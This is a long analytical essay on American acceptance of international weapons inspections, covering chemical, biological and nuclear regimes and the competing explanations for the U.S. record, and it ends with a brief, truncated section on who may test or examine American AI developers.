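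Carpenter, one of the experts, acknowledged that monitoring would be difficult. He rated the difficulty of monitoring a nuclear treaty at 1, a chemical treaty at 10 to 100, and a biological treaty at 100 to 1,000. The experts had volunteered to design inspections, so they were probably more optimistic than their industry as a whole. Without trials, neither they nor the skeptics could show who was right.

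### The Russian visit to Pfizer

Drug companies could point to one real visit, by Russian officials to a Pfizer plant in Indiana in February 1994. The United States, Britain and Russia had agreed in September 1992 to visit each other's biological sites, mainly because Washington and London suspected that Russia was continuing the Soviet germ weapons program. A communiqué quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1992) said that visits would include "unlimited access", samples, conversations with staff, and audio and video recording, provided the visitors respected confidential information.

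The State Department coordinated the visit and handled it badly, and the industry became warier of international inspections. The industry seems to have objected mainly to how officials ran the visit. No particular trade secret is publicly known to have reached a competitor as a result.

The Pfizer visit is a poor guide to what the protocol would have brought, because the Russians represented a rival government and the communiqué promised far more access than the protocol's routine visits would have given. But it showed companies that their government might offer access to a private plant to get something it wanted abroad. At the time, American and British experts were trying, mostly without success, to enter suspicious buildings in Russia, and they could hardly ask for this while keeping Russians out of American plants. The visit may help explain why PhRMA later wanted site managers to control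 access.

Chemical plants have a much longer record of inspections. No confirmed theft of a trade secret by an OPCW inspector seems to be public. Tucker's detailed 2001 article on the faults of chemical inspections criticized the limits on inspectors and mentioned no theft. Hosts had even gained the right to keep an inspector's recording equipment if they claimed it still held data unrelated to the treaty. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company may notice a theft only when a foreign competitor starts selling a similar product at a lower price, and even then it might not connect this with an inspection years earlier. Still, the inspected companies were more willing than American officials to give inspectors access, which suggests they did not think inspectors were stealing their secrets.

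### Why the two industries disagreed

Chemical makers had a commercial reason to support ratification in 1997. The treaty would restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed outside it, with the main penalties starting in 2000, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Some companies also hoped that membership would lead Washington to relax its export controls, which Dow complained were hurting its business. Drug makers seem to have faced no similar threat if the United States rejected the protocol. But the CMA had supported a ban since 1978, long before the trade penalties existed, so trade explains its later lobbying better than its original decision.

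Early participation also mattered, though the chemical and drug industries differed less in this respect than it first appears. The CMA spent about 14 years on the negotiations and could test the rules in its members' plants. Drug companies also had a say, as PhRMA published its position early in the protocol talks. The draft protocol's managed access rules were nearly identical to those the chemical industry had helped write, but drug companies still opposed routine visits.

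The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regularly inspects drug makers' factories, so if experience with government inspectors made companies less nervous, drug makers should have been the more willing of the two industries. CSIS's experts found 16 similarities between the FDA's practices and their own plan for trial inspections. They thought the trials would be more burdensome only in the size of the team and possibly the length of the visit. But a company may reasonably trust an American official bound by American law more than an inspector who will go home to another country.

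The value of a single strain explains much of the fear, but not why PhRMA accepted investigations of accusations while opposing routine visits. An investigator could steal a strain as easily as a routine visitor could, and would probably ask to see more. But investigations would have been rare, while any declared plant could receive a routine visit without being accused of anything. Companies seem to have weighed the risk of each visit against the reason for it, and they saw little reason for routine ones.

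Reputation was probably the main reason the chemical and drug industries disagreed about inspections. Chemical companies had been associated with poison gas and napalm, so supporting inspections improved their image. Most drug companies had no such association, and a visit by weapons inspectors could only raise the question of whether a company that made vaccines was also making anthrax.

### Objections that officials made on companies' behalf

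The American government at first favored the chemical industry's 1991 proposal for wider inspections. It then realized that routine inspectors might visit highly sensitive military sites that made or stored the listed chemicals, and its negotiators and some developing countries pushed to narrow the rules. The final treaty covered more plants than earlier drafts but fewer than the companies had suggested. American negotiators often talked about protecting trade secrets, but OTA found that protecting national security secrets was a much greater problem in the talks.

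The same thing happened in Congress, where the opening statement at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in April 1997 warned that foreign competitors would use the chemical treaty for industrial espionage. Some businesses may have shared this fear, since the president of the United States Business and Industrial Council was a witness, but the chemical industry's main association supported ratification. Before inspections began, the Commerce Department promised Congress that it would work at "maximizing protections of company confidential information". Its officials could claim to be keeping that promise when they later refused inspectors access that the companies were ready to discuss.

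Drug companies had their own objections to the biological protocol, but the US government went further than they did. Mahley told Congress that revealing process information would endanger the whole biotechnology industry, and the government then rejected even the declarations and investigations that PhRMA had said it could accept. European drug companies had also objected to routine visits, but their governments kept supporting the protocol.

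## 1967 to 2026: Nuclear safeguards at American sites and the national-security exclusion

Fear for trade secrets shaped nuclear inspections too, but here foreign governments raised it, and they wanted inspectors in American plants. In the 1960s the United States was negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which would let five countries keep their nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members would give up such weapons and accept safeguards, the IAEA's checks on whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Inspectors count the material, seal containers, install cameras and return to check that none is missing. Countries such as West Germany and Japan worried that safeguards would cost their companies money and expose their secrets, while American competitors avoided both.

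President Lyndon Johnson replied in 1967 that the United States would accept the same safeguards at its own civilian facilities, except those with direct national security significance. Powell (2002), in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, calls this offer critical to winning over Germany and Japan. The United States had no obligation to accept these inspections, and they could not serve their usual purpose of showing whether a country is secretly diverting material to bombs, because the United States was making bombs openly.

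### A list of 245 facilities

The United States and the IAEA signed a "voluntary offer" agreement in November 1977, and it came into force on December 9, 1980. Under the agreement, the United States gives the IAEA a list of eligible civilian facilities. The IAEA may apply safeguards at any of them but does not have to, whereas in Germany or Japan it must apply safeguards at all civilian facilities. When the Senate approved the agreement, it required the President to give Congress 60 days' notice before adding a facility to the list. Congress can block the addition by joint resolution.

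The figures below come from testimony and a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimate in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004).

| Voluntary offer, early 2004 | Number |
|---|---|
| Eligible facilities | About 245, of which 35 belonged to the Energy Department |
| Eligible Defense Department facilities | None |
| Facilities inspected since the early 1980s | 18 (State Department) or 19 (CBO) |
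| Most facilities inspected in any one year | 5 |
| Facilities under inspection at the time | 4, each visited monthly |

The IAEA was inspecting those four sites at Washington's request. It had stopped inspecting American facilities in 1993 to save money. It returned in 1994, when the United States agreed to pay for it to monitor several tons of weapons-usable material that the military no longer needed. Three of the four sites belonged to the Energy Department, and the fourth was a company's plant in Lynchburg, Virginia. Joseph Biden, still the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, called the voluntary offer "more symbolic than real", according to the Congressional Record's *Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004).

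Johnson's offer therefore gave foreign companies equal treatment in principle but not in practice. A German reactor operator could expect inspections, while in 2004 fewer than 2 percent of eligible American facilities were under inspection. The United States had not turned inspectors away, but the IAEA had little money or reason to send them. Its largest contributors had frozen its budget in real terms from 1985 to 2003, and the inspections were meant to detect weapons programs, which the United States was already known to have.

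### What the Additional Protocol changed

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium close to a building they had visited for years, in places they had no right to inspect. The IAEA's members responded with the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text for strengthening each country's safeguards agreement. It requires a country to declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make nuclear equipment, and research. It also lets inspectors who are already at a nuclear site ask to see any other building there on two hours' notice, and in some circumstances lets them visit places the country has not declared.

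The negotiations in 1996 and 1997 repeated the argument of the 1960s. Germany, Japan, Canada, Belgium and Spain led the opposition to strong rules, and said that the United States had little credibility demanding rules that would not apply to it. President Clinton then promised that the United States would accept the whole text, except for places and activities of direct national security significance. Norman Wulf, who led the American delegation, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that without this promise there might have been no protocol at all. He was defending his own work, but his claim is plausible, because the countries he named had their own plants to protect and good reason to want American competitors to carry the same burden.

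The United States signed its Additional Protocol on June 12, 1998. The text follows the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol word for word, apart from two additions in its first article. Article 1.b, the national-security exclusion, frees the United States from applying the Protocol wherever this would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance" or to "locations or information associated with such ...". Article 1.c lets the United States use managed access to protect the same things when it admits inspectors. Other countries may use managed access only to meet safety and security requirements, or to protect trade secrets or information that could help someone build a bomb.

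According to the official analysis in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, the United States has "sole discretion" to decide whether an activity has direct national security significance and is therefore excluded. The IAEA cannot appeal these decisions. In April 2002 Kenneth Brill, the American ambassador to the IAEA, wrote to its Director General that they were "a unilateral prerogative" and that Washington would make "full and repeated use" of its rights under Article 1. He got no reply. Senate staff later asked IAEA officials about the letter and found no sign that the officials objected.

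The word "direct" limits the national-security exclusion somewhat. Linton Brooks, whose agency maintained the American nuclear stockpile, told senators that the exclusion was "not a national inconvenience exemption". But the government classified the principles for applying the exclusion, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials interpret "direct".

Mark Esper, then a Pentagon official and later Secretary of Defense, testified in January 2004 that the United States could "deny access to IAEA inspectors anytime, anyplace". Twenty years earlier, people had used almost the same phrase to describe the access Washington was demanding from Moscow. Unlike the President's power to refuse chemical inspections, the national-security exclusion in Article 1.b is part of the agreement itself, so a refusal under it would be legal.

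### Ten and a half years from signature to force

The Senate consented to the Protocol on March 31, 2004, by a standing vote, and the Congressional Record gives neither names nor totals. The committee had approved it by 19 votes to 0. The Chemical Weapons Convention had met far more resistance in 1997, and the exclusion probably explains much of the difference, because it left critics little to ask for. Even the Bush administration, which had rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001, urged the Senate to approve this one. The committee's chairman, Richard Lugar, made a point of asking whether John Bolton supported it, and the State Department's witness said he did.

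The Senate attached two conditions. Before bringing the Protocol into force, the President had to certify that within 180 days the government would have rules for using the exclusion and managed access, and would have trained staff at sensitive sites. The President also had to certify that the government would by then have finished its vulnerability assessments, in which specialists work out what an inspector could learn at a site and how to prevent it. The CBO expected an assessment at an Energy Department site to take about ten engineers five working days and to cost $220,000.

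Most of the eight understandings require the President to keep Congress informed. He must notify it of sites added to or removed from the declaration, leaks of confidential business information, and any new side agreements with the IAEA. He must also report each year on other countries' protocols and on American help to the IAEA. Another understanding adopted the principles of Brill's letter, and the remaining two protected nuclear weapons data and the Senate's role in amendments. None reduced inspectors' access below what the exclusion already allowed.

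The Protocol came into force on January 6, 2009.

| Stage | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| The executive branch prepares to send the Protocol to the Senate | June 1998 to May 2002 | 4 years |
| The Senate considers it | May 2002 to March 2004 | 2 years |
| Congress passes the implementing legislation | March 2004 to December 2006 | 2¾ years |
| Agencies finish their rules and preparations | December 2006 to January 2009 | 2 years |

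Agencies could not complete their rules until Congress had passed the legislation. The Pentagon and the Energy Department had assessed ten sites in 1999 and 2000, but by 2004 the assumptions behind that work were out of date, and the Pentagon wanted clear guidance before it updated its assessments. The Pentagon also worried about secrets at places it did not own, because more than 500 laboratories, universities and factories might have to open to inspectors, and many of them worked for the military. The government did not have to hurry because, as Brooks told the committee, "We control the timing."

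Congress passed the act implementing the Protocol in December 2006 as part of a law on nuclear trade with India. Like the chemical act, it lets a private owner refuse entry, but the government can then seek an administrative warrant. It also forbids the government from declaring any Defense or Energy Department site that has direct national security significance. The Protocol allows the United States to exclude such sites, but the act requires it to do so at these two departments. Officials still decide which sites qualify.

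The CBO estimated that extra inspections in the United States would cost the IAEA about $240,000 a year. American agencies would spend $20 million to $30 million preparing for them and then $10 million to $15 million a year, mostly on protecting military and commercial secrets. After the first year, the United States would spend at least $40 on preparation for every dollar the IAEA spent on inspections.

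### A request to visit a factory near Los Alamos

Suppose a company makes parts for uranium centrifuges in a business park near Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In a back room, it also makes components for the laboratory under a secret contract.

The most important decision, whether to declare the site at all, comes before any inspector asks to visit. The company has to report its location and the scale of its centrifuge work to the Commerce Department, which collects such reports for the American declaration. Other agencies can review the entry before it is included. If the Energy Department thinks that even a supervised visit would expose the secret contract, it can have the company left out. Brooks described his department's policy to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee by saying, "If we can't provide access, we won't declare the activity." In most cases, then,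 the site would not be declared, and nobody would need to turn inspectors away.

If the agencies decide that a locked door is enough and declare the centrifuge work, the IAEA still cannot visit the factory just to check the declaration. It needs an unanswered question or an inconsistency, for example if the company reports exporting 300 centrifuge parts to a country that reports receiving 500. The IAEA would normally have to ask Washington about the difference first, and it would not send inspectors to New Mexico if the answer was satisfactory.

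If the answer did not satisfy the IAEA, the agency could request access in writing, giving its reasons and at least 24 hours' notice. The United States had to approve each inspector in advance. By 2004 it had rejected about ten candidates in a decade, and it had told the IAEA that it would not accept anyone from a state sponsor of terrorism.

The exclusion could still stop the visit at this stage. According to the official analysis, the decision belongs "solely" to the department whose secrets are at risk. Here that would be the Energy Department, although the factory falls under the Commerce Department. Esper said that any agency with a security interest could invoke the exclusion before or during an inspection, even if another agency was in charge. The committee asked what would happen if two agencies disagreed and whether the President could settle the dispute, but the published report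 omits the answer.

If the visit went ahead, escorts would keep the back room closed and use managed access to hide anything else connected with the secret contract. The inspectors could look at the production line and compare the company's shipping records with the export figures, which might be enough to explain the missing 200 parts. They probably could not take samples. Dust from a work surface can reveal what people have handled nearby, and Brill's letter had ruled out sampling at any current or former weapons production site. A private business park might not count as one, but the Energy Department could invoke the exclusion if it thought the dust would reveal something secret.

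If the United States refused the visit altogether, the IAEA could do very little. The Protocol normally requires a host that cannot provide access to a factory like this one to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means, but the exclusion also removes that duty. When a country without nuclear weapons refuses a visit, the refusal can be evidence of cheating, and the IAEA's board can take the matter to the Security Council. A refusal by the United States would show only that the government had something secret near Los Alamos, which is already well known.

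No other government could force an inspection either, because the Protocol has no equivalent of a challenge inspection and only the IAEA can request access.

### An example to others or a symbolic gesture

Susan Burk, the acting assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, testified that safeguards in the United States served a "basically political purpose". They showed that the country supported the system and was willing to accept a fair share of its cost. American officials did not claim that inspectors' visits would verify anything about American weapons. Officials expected few new visits. The CBO assumed that inspectors would add one commercial site to each monthly trip, or twelve visits a year, while Brooks expected requests to visit Energy Department sites only in rare circumstances.

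The Pentagon applied the exclusion to all its own facilities under the voluntary offer and planned to do the same under the Protocol. Other uses are hard to count because an excluded site is simply left off a list. The Senate required the President to tell Congress when he removes a declared site for security reasons, but the notice may be classified, and the requirement does not cover sites that were never declared.

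The two negotiations provide the best evidence that the American example mattered. In the 1960s and again in the 1990s, allies with large nuclear industries resisted inspections until a President promised that the United States would accept them too. Some of these governments then used the promise to persuade their own legislatures. By March 2004, 81 countries had signed additional protocols and 39 had brought them into force.

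Those 39 did not wait for the United States, whose own Protocol was still before the Senate. The American promise and signature were evidently the main influence on them, and actual visits to American plants mattered little. Biden argued that ratification would take away an excuse from countries such as Iran, but the United States took almost five more years to ratify. Iran signed in December 2003 more because its secret program had been exposed than because of anything happening in the Senate.

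Wulf expected the IAEA to be most interested in the nuclear exports that the United States would report under the Protocol, because these reports could help it find a hidden program in the country that bought the equipment. A complete American declaration would therefore have some practical use even if no inspector ever visited an American factory.

The United States accepted the broadest protocol of the five recognized nuclear powers. Brooks said that Russia's and China's were much narrower. Britain agreed that it might allow sampling over wide areas, but only to help find secret work in countries without nuclear weapons. Yet the United States was the last of the five to bring its protocol into force, after China in 2002, Britain and France in 2004 and Russia in 2007.

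The Protocol's broader text mainly adds paperwork. In 2004 the State Department estimated that about 1,775 American sites could be open to inspection under the Protocol. About 1,000 of them were abandoned uranium mines, which the CBO thought inspectors would probably never visit.

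## Explanations for the American record, tested against the cases

The United States accepted a broader nuclear protocol than the other four recognized nuclear powers, but with a clause that lets it keep inspectors away from anything it considers sensitive. Scholars and officials have attributed mixed results like this to a principled objection to international authority, the Senate, a habit of claiming exemptions from rules meant for everyone, or a calculation about secrets. Each of these four explanations leads to a different prediction about which inspections Washington will accept.

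| Regime | Reciprocity | Inspectorate | Private American sites | American right to refuse a visit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile treaties (INF, START I, New START) | Direct, with each side inspecting the other | Party-on-party | A few defense contractors' plants | None at listed sites | Accepted, with inspections from 1988 to 2020 apart from a short gap |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Indirect, with the same duties for all members | International (OPCW) | Thousands of commercial plants | None in the treaty, but Congress added one in section 307 | Accepted, with three exemptions |
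| Biological weapons protocol (2001 text) | Indirect, with the same duties for all members | International (a new organization) | Vaccine plants and laboratories | Host decides what routine visitors see | Rejected |
| Nuclear safeguards | Weak, since the United States volunteers for what most members must accept | International (IAEA) | Civilian nuclear sites and, since 2009, related factories and laboratories | Yes, through the national-security exclusion | Accepted |

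Four regimes are too few to decide between the explanations, and several of the conditions in the table change together. The missile treaties had direct reciprocity, party-on-party inspection and very few private sites, so the table can't show which of these mattered. Episodes within a single regime, where one condition changed and the rest stayed the same, are often more useful.

### Sovereigntism

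Bolton (2000) divided Americans into two parties in *Should We Take Global Governance Seriously?*, a year before he became under secretary of state for arms control. He describes the "Globalists" as a small, educated group who want international bodies to take over decisions from national governments, and the "Americanists" as nearly everyone else, who reject the idea as soon as someone explains it to them.

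Bolton's main concern was who gets to decide. American voters had argued about the death penalty for decades and had broadly kept it. Then a United Nations rapporteur from Senegal came to examine American executions. His 40-page report recommended human rights training for judges. Bolton thought most Americans would wonder where the United Nations got the authority to make such judgments. He believed that accepting even good advice from such a source would weaken Americans' right to govern themselves.

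Jeremy Rabkin, a political scientist at Cornell, added that the United States was rich and strong enough that it "can afford to safeguard its sovereignty" (quoted in Spiro 2000, *The New Sovereigntists*). He thought other countries would often adapt to its preferences because they want access to its markets.

Neither man was writing mainly about arms inspections, but their position implies that Washington should resist inspectors who answer to an international body, and may tolerate officials sent by another government under a bargain that either side can end.

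The Soviet inspectors in Utah therefore fit sovereigntism better than they first appear to. In 1981 the Reagan administration cast the only vote against a World Health Organization code on marketing breast milk substitutes, while 118 countries voted for it. Bolton credits the administration with stopping a series of international codes. In 1988 the same administration let Soviet officers live near a rocket plant. These decisions are consistent if the administration objected to international bodies making rules for Americans but not to foreigners checking compliance with an agreement.

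Other decisions are harder to reconcile with sovereigntism. In 1984 the same administration proposed opening American government sites to an international team with no right of refusal. In 1987 it cut back its inspection demands in the missile talks, even though no international body was involved. Later, OPCW inspectors spent 26 years at Army depots.

Bolton himself praised challenge inspections and supported the nuclear protocol once in office. He could do so without contradiction because section 307 and the national-security exclusion left the final decision to Americans. Sovereigntism explains this demand for the final decision better than it explains whether the United States admits inspectors at all. Yet the biological protocol also gave the host the final decision on what routine visitors could see, and the administration Bolton served in still rejected it.

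Sovereigntist opinions are also a poor guide to how a politician will vote on inspections. In January 2000 Joseph Biden told a hearing that no senator shared the view of Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, that only the Security Council could make the use of force legitimate. Bolton quotes him to show that the Americanist view had support in both parties, yet Biden had led the opposition to section 307.

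Spiro, a law professor, calls the sovereigntist position "international law a la carte". He answers that member states control international organizations closely, and that a country outside a regime loses its say in the rules. He also complains that arguing about sovereignty lets people avoid debating a particular treaty's merits. Spiro expected economic pressure to bring the United States into line with international rules, even those of regimes it refused to join. The chemical treaty only partly supports this. The prospect of trade penalties gave companies a reason to lobby for ratification in 1997, but no such pressure has removed the three exemptions, which are still law 28 years after Congress passed them.

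### Senate politics

Most advanced democracies ratify treaties by a legislative majority. In *Explaining the Paradox of American Human Rights Policy*, Moravcsik (2003) argues that the American two-thirds rule gives a determined minority a veto. He adds that the chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, usually a strong conservative since the Second World War, can make ratification even harder. Up to 2000, the Senate had never approved an international human rights treaty when Democrats held fewer than 55 seats. Democrats had held at least that many in only half of the postwar sessions, so the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence.

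Moravcsik was explaining human rights policy. If his explanation also applied to inspections, Republican Senates would block inspection treaties, and senators, more than the executive branch, would set the limits on inspectors.

Republican Senates approved both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear protocol. Inspection treaties, unlike human rights treaties, seem to attract support from both parties, perhaps because the Pentagon often supports them and they deal with other countries' weapons, which conservatives also fear.

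The Senate did affect timing. Adams, the pseudonymous government lawyer, listed several reasons why the Clinton administration withdrew the chemical treaty in September 1996. Senate Republicans did not want to give the President a diplomatic victory before an election. Former cabinet officers and the Republican presidential candidate had withdrawn their support. The administration had also mishandled the drafting of the implementing legislation, and some people had constitutional doubts. Seven months later, the Senate easily approved the same text, after the election had passed and the treaty's critics had obtained 28 conditions.

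The two-thirds rule for treaties explains less than is often assumed. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, so the treaty would have failed under a simple majority rule too. Section 307 was part of an ordinary law, so it did not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

Presidents also imposed limits before senators could ask for them. Johnson's 1967 offer excluded sites with direct national security significance, and the Reagan administration's 1984 draft exempted most private property from compulsory inspection. The biological protocol is the clearest problem for this explanation, because the executive branch rejected it without sending it to the Senate.

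A defender of the explanation can say that presidents anticipate what senators will do. Bolton describes Clinton backing away from the landmines convention and the International Criminal Court partly because defeat in the Senate was almost certain. Mahley also mentioned the Senate in 2001. But an administration worried only about votes could have signed the protocol and left it unratified, which was not unusual. Of the 12 major human rights treaties that Moravcsik lists, five had gone without the Senate's consent for years or decades. The administration could also have kept negotiating for terms that senators might accept. The Bush administration instead said that no changes could fix the text, which suggests that it objected to the protocol itself.

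### Exceptionalism

Many governments are hypocritical about international rules, but Ignatieff argues in *American Exceptionalism and Human Rights* that the United States needs explaining because it promotes the rules more energetically than almost any other country and also stays outside them. It joins agreements but exempts itself from parts of them, a practice he calls "exemptionalism". He says it also judges itself and its friends more gently than its enemies, and keeps foreign legal standards out of its courts.

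The prediction is that Washington will demand a strong inspection regime for everyone and then obtain a softer one for itself. The chemical treaty fits this almost perfectly. The nuclear protocol fits too, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty already treats the five nuclear powers differently from other states, so the United States did not create all of the unequal treatment.

The missile treaties do not fit, because Moscow and Washington accepted the same duties. Moscow could have shut American inspectors out of Votkinsk if Washington had shut Soviet inspectors out of Magna, whereas no member of the OPCW could retaliate comparably. This supports one of the causes Ignatieff considers, that powerful countries exempt themselves because nobody can stop them. The dates also support it. The United States had no serious rival when Congress wrote the chemical exemptions in 1997 and 1998, or when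 the Bush administration rejected the biological protocol in 2001.

Power cannot explain why the United States helped to create these rules. Ignatieff thinks a sense of mission is also needed. If American leaders see their values as a model for the world, they will want other countries to adopt them and see little reason to submit to foreign scrutiny themselves. The Heritage Foundation's complaint that the chemical treaty overlooked America's special role is a fairly pure example of this attitude. It is much harder to find among the companies and officials who prepared carefully for Soviet visitors in 1988.

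Harold Koh, a law professor who had served as an assistant secretary of state under Clinton, distinguishes between the forms of American exceptionalism in *Foreword*, the opening essay of a law review symposium. He considers double standards the most destructive and worries less about late ratification, because the United States often obeys treaties it hasn't joined. The country took 37 years to ratify the Genocide Convention, and nobody plausibly accused American officials of genocide in the meantime.

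Inspections are meant to let other countries see that a government is complying. If the United States keeps inspectors away from a site where it has no chemical weapons, foreign governments will not learn whether it is hiding some there.

Exceptionalism describes the chemical exemptions well but explains their causes less well. Two of the causes Ignatieff discusses, American institutions and conservative politics, overlap with the Senate explanation. Exceptionalism also does not explain why the United States rejected the biological protocol outright, because an administration that wanted only an exemption could have tried to negotiate one.

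### Calculation

Inspectors who can confirm that a base has no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Inspections have to reveal enough to expose cheating without endangering the country that allows them. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem has prevented more agreements than domestic politics has.

They set this out in a mathematical model in which one state can secretly build weapons and another rewards it for not doing so. The second state withdraws the reward if it detects cheating. In any period, the probability that a cheater is exposed is

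λ + τ(1 − λ)

Here λ is the probability that the secret effort produces a weapon, which everyone then notices, and τ is the probability that the second state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. Suppose λ is 0.1. If τ is 0.2 with spies and satellites alone, a cheater faces a 28 percent chance of exposure. If inspectors raise τ to 0.9, the chance is 91 percent, and cheating looks much less attractive.

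But inspections can also improve the second state's prospects in a war or an arms race. In the model, a state that opens itself to inspectors may be worse off if the agreement later collapses. When inspectors need to see a great deal to catch a cheater, there may be no level of access that both sides can accept.

By the same reasoning, the United States might be a reluctant host because its excellent satellites and spies already make its τ fairly high without inspectors, and because it has more advanced military technology to protect than almost any other country. It should be willing to accept inspections that reveal little at home and provide information about other countries that its own intelligence can't.

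The missile treaties fit this explanation well, since Soviet inspectors at Magna could measure cargo without going inside the plant. The American retreat of 1987 fits too. Coe and Vaynman find that throughout the Cold War the superpowers mostly limited weapons they could monitor from outside, and agreed to inspections in the rare cases where they thought the risk was mild.

The need for intelligence doesn't by itself explain why the United States rejected biological inspections. Satellites can count missile silos but can't see what is growing in a fermenter, so the United States should have wanted inspectors more for germ weapons than for missiles. A calculation of gains and losses explains the rejection only if officials also believed that inspectors would find almost nothing, as Mahley said they did. The inspectors in Iraq showed that he exaggerated. But the secret biodefense projects did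 give Washington an unusually large amount to lose.

Chemical plants are also a difficult case, because the United States accepted inspections that a strict calculation might have led it to refuse. It opened thousands of plants to international inspectors although its intelligence chief doubted that the treaty would expose cheaters. However, commercial plants hold few military secrets, their owners had asked for more inspections, and the government was already scrapping its own chemical weapons. Most of the military risk came from challenge inspections, and section 307 addressed that risk with a power to refuse them. Calculation therefore explains the treaty and the refusal power reasonably well, but not the exemption for weak mixtures, which protected no military secret.

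Nuclear safeguards raise a different problem for the cost-benefit explanation. Washington learned nothing new from inspections in the United States, which were valuable because they helped persuade West Germany and Japan to accept the same. It is reasonable to count that as a benefit, but anyone who can add benefits afterward can make the explanation fit every decision. The explanation is more convincing where officials described the costs and benefits at the time, as they did to the Senate in 2004.

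In a book she wrote alone, Vaynman argues that arms control can become possible when there is political change inside a country, such as a new leader or social unrest. A government that expects its rival to cheat may then take a chance on an agreement with intensive verification. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in Moscow in 1985, and the missile treaty followed within three years. Neither American institutions nor the American need for secrecy had changed in the meantime. None of the other explanations accounts for this very well, because they all concern causes in Washington.

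### Prisons, airlines and banks

Evidence from outside arms control helps distinguish fear of losing military secrets from a wider dislike of foreign scrutiny. The United States belongs to the Convention against Torture and reports to the committee that oversees it. When Koh presented the first American report in Geneva, the committee asked why his government did not keep a single set of statistics on torture. He replied that federal and state agencies did count such cases, but under other names, such as police brutality.

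This scrutiny goes no further than questions in Geneva. The United States has not joined the convention's Optional Protocol, which allows international experts to visit prisons and other places of detention. Its response to individual UN investigators has varied. The one who annoyed Bolton was able to carry out his study of executions, but Ignatieff's list of the country's breaches of its commitments includes a failure to cooperate with investigators who wanted access to American facilities.

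Military calculation can't explain a reluctance to admit visitors to an ordinary county jail, which has no military secrets to protect. Federalism, one of the institutional causes Moravcsik discusses, explains it better. When he wrote, only 19 of more than 3,700 prisoners on American death rows were in federal prisons. A President who agreed to international prison visits would mostly be opening institutions that belong to state and local governments.

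By contrast, the United States takes part in aviation safety audits by the International Civil Aviation Organization and in regular reviews of its economy by the International Monetary Fund. Sovereigntism that objects to all international supervision does not easily explain this. These reviews deal mainly with federal agencies, and Americans benefit when foreign airlines are safe and foreign banks are sound. Moravcsik notes that many of the groups opposing enforceable human rights treaties support binding commitments on trade; their attitude to international authority seems to depend on its purpose.

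### Whether the United States is unusual

*Universal Exceptionalism in International Law* (2011) argues that all major powers take distinctive approaches to international law that suit their values and interests, and discusses China and the European Union alongside the United States. The record on inspections supports this argument.

Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency process a year after it invaded Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. China and India joined Russia in trying to use consultations to impede challenge inspections. India also gave itself the power to refuse inspections and banned the export of samples, as Congress had already done.

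Britain and France also have mixed records. Coe and Vaynman write that between the world wars Britain resisted inspections because they might reveal how weak its forces were, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany remained weaker. After 1997, France helped win hosts the right to copy chemical inspectors' notebooks, while Britain tested challenge inspections at its own sensitive sites and found that it could always offer some access. Both brought their nuclear protocols into force almost five years before the United States did. Moravcsik points out that they were also among the early skeptics of a strong International Criminal Court, along with Russia, China and Israel.

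Britain's interwar fears show that a country doesn't need superior technology to dislike inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s because it expected the United States to use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it still had banned weapons to hide.

American resistance to inspections is therefore ordinary for a major power, but the gap between American demands and American law is less ordinary. No other government in this comparison proposed compulsory short-notice inspections of its own military sites and then, 14 years later, authorized its leader to refuse any chemical inspection. The United States has also hosted many inspections, which complicates a simple charge of hypocrisy. Of the other countries here, probably only Russia has opened its nuclear forces to a rival's inspectors on a similar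 scale.

### How far the explanations reach

Calculation best explains whether Washington accepts an inspection regime at all. It accounts for the missile treaties, the retreat from "anytime, anywhere" and the national-security exclusion, as well as the biological protocol if officials sincerely believed that inspections would not work. Senate politics explains the delay to the chemical treaty and many of its conditions. Sovereigntism is most useful for explaining why Americans wanted the final say over international inspectors in particular, and exceptionalism for explaining why they could claim it without offering other countries the same right.

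None of the four explanations accounts for how American officials behaved at the inspected sites. They refused to weigh containers at Army depots and resisted access that chemical companies would have granted. The Senate had not told them to do this, and at commercial plants there was often no military secret to protect.

A plausible reason is that officials risked more by allowing access than by refusing it. An escort who lets an inspector see too much may be blamed for a leak, while one who refuses causes a dispute in The Hague at worst. The incentives were different at Magna, where an unreasonable refusal could have made work harder for the American inspectors at Votkinsk.

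## 2023 to 2026: Who may examine American AI developers

As of December 2026, no treaty provides for inspections of American AI companies, and no foreign or international inspector has a legal right to enter an American AI laboratory or data center. Outsiders do test the companies' most advanced systems, known as frontier models, and some of these testers work for foreign governments.

Testing a model is narrower than inspecting a company. An evaluator in London can send a model thousands of requests over the internet, such as requests for help breaking into a computer network or growing a dangerous germ, and grade the answers. The results don't show whether the company has a stronger model it hasn't mentioned, or how many chips are training the next one. To find that out, an inspector would have to examine the company's records or equipment.

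| Who examines | Basis | What they can insist on | Entry to American premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal testers | Agreement with each company | Only what the company has agreed to | Not needed for testing a model |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Only what the company has agreed to | Probably, by invitation |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary pledge | Only what the company has agreed to | Yes, by invitation |
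| State governments | State law | Published safety documents and incident reports, and audits in Illinois | Perhaps by an auditor |
| Federal Trade Commission | Federal law | Documents and testimony | Not needed for either |
| UK AI Security Institute | Agreement with each company | Only what the company has agreed to | Not needed for testing a model |
| European Commission | European law | Documents and access to the model, including its source code | None |

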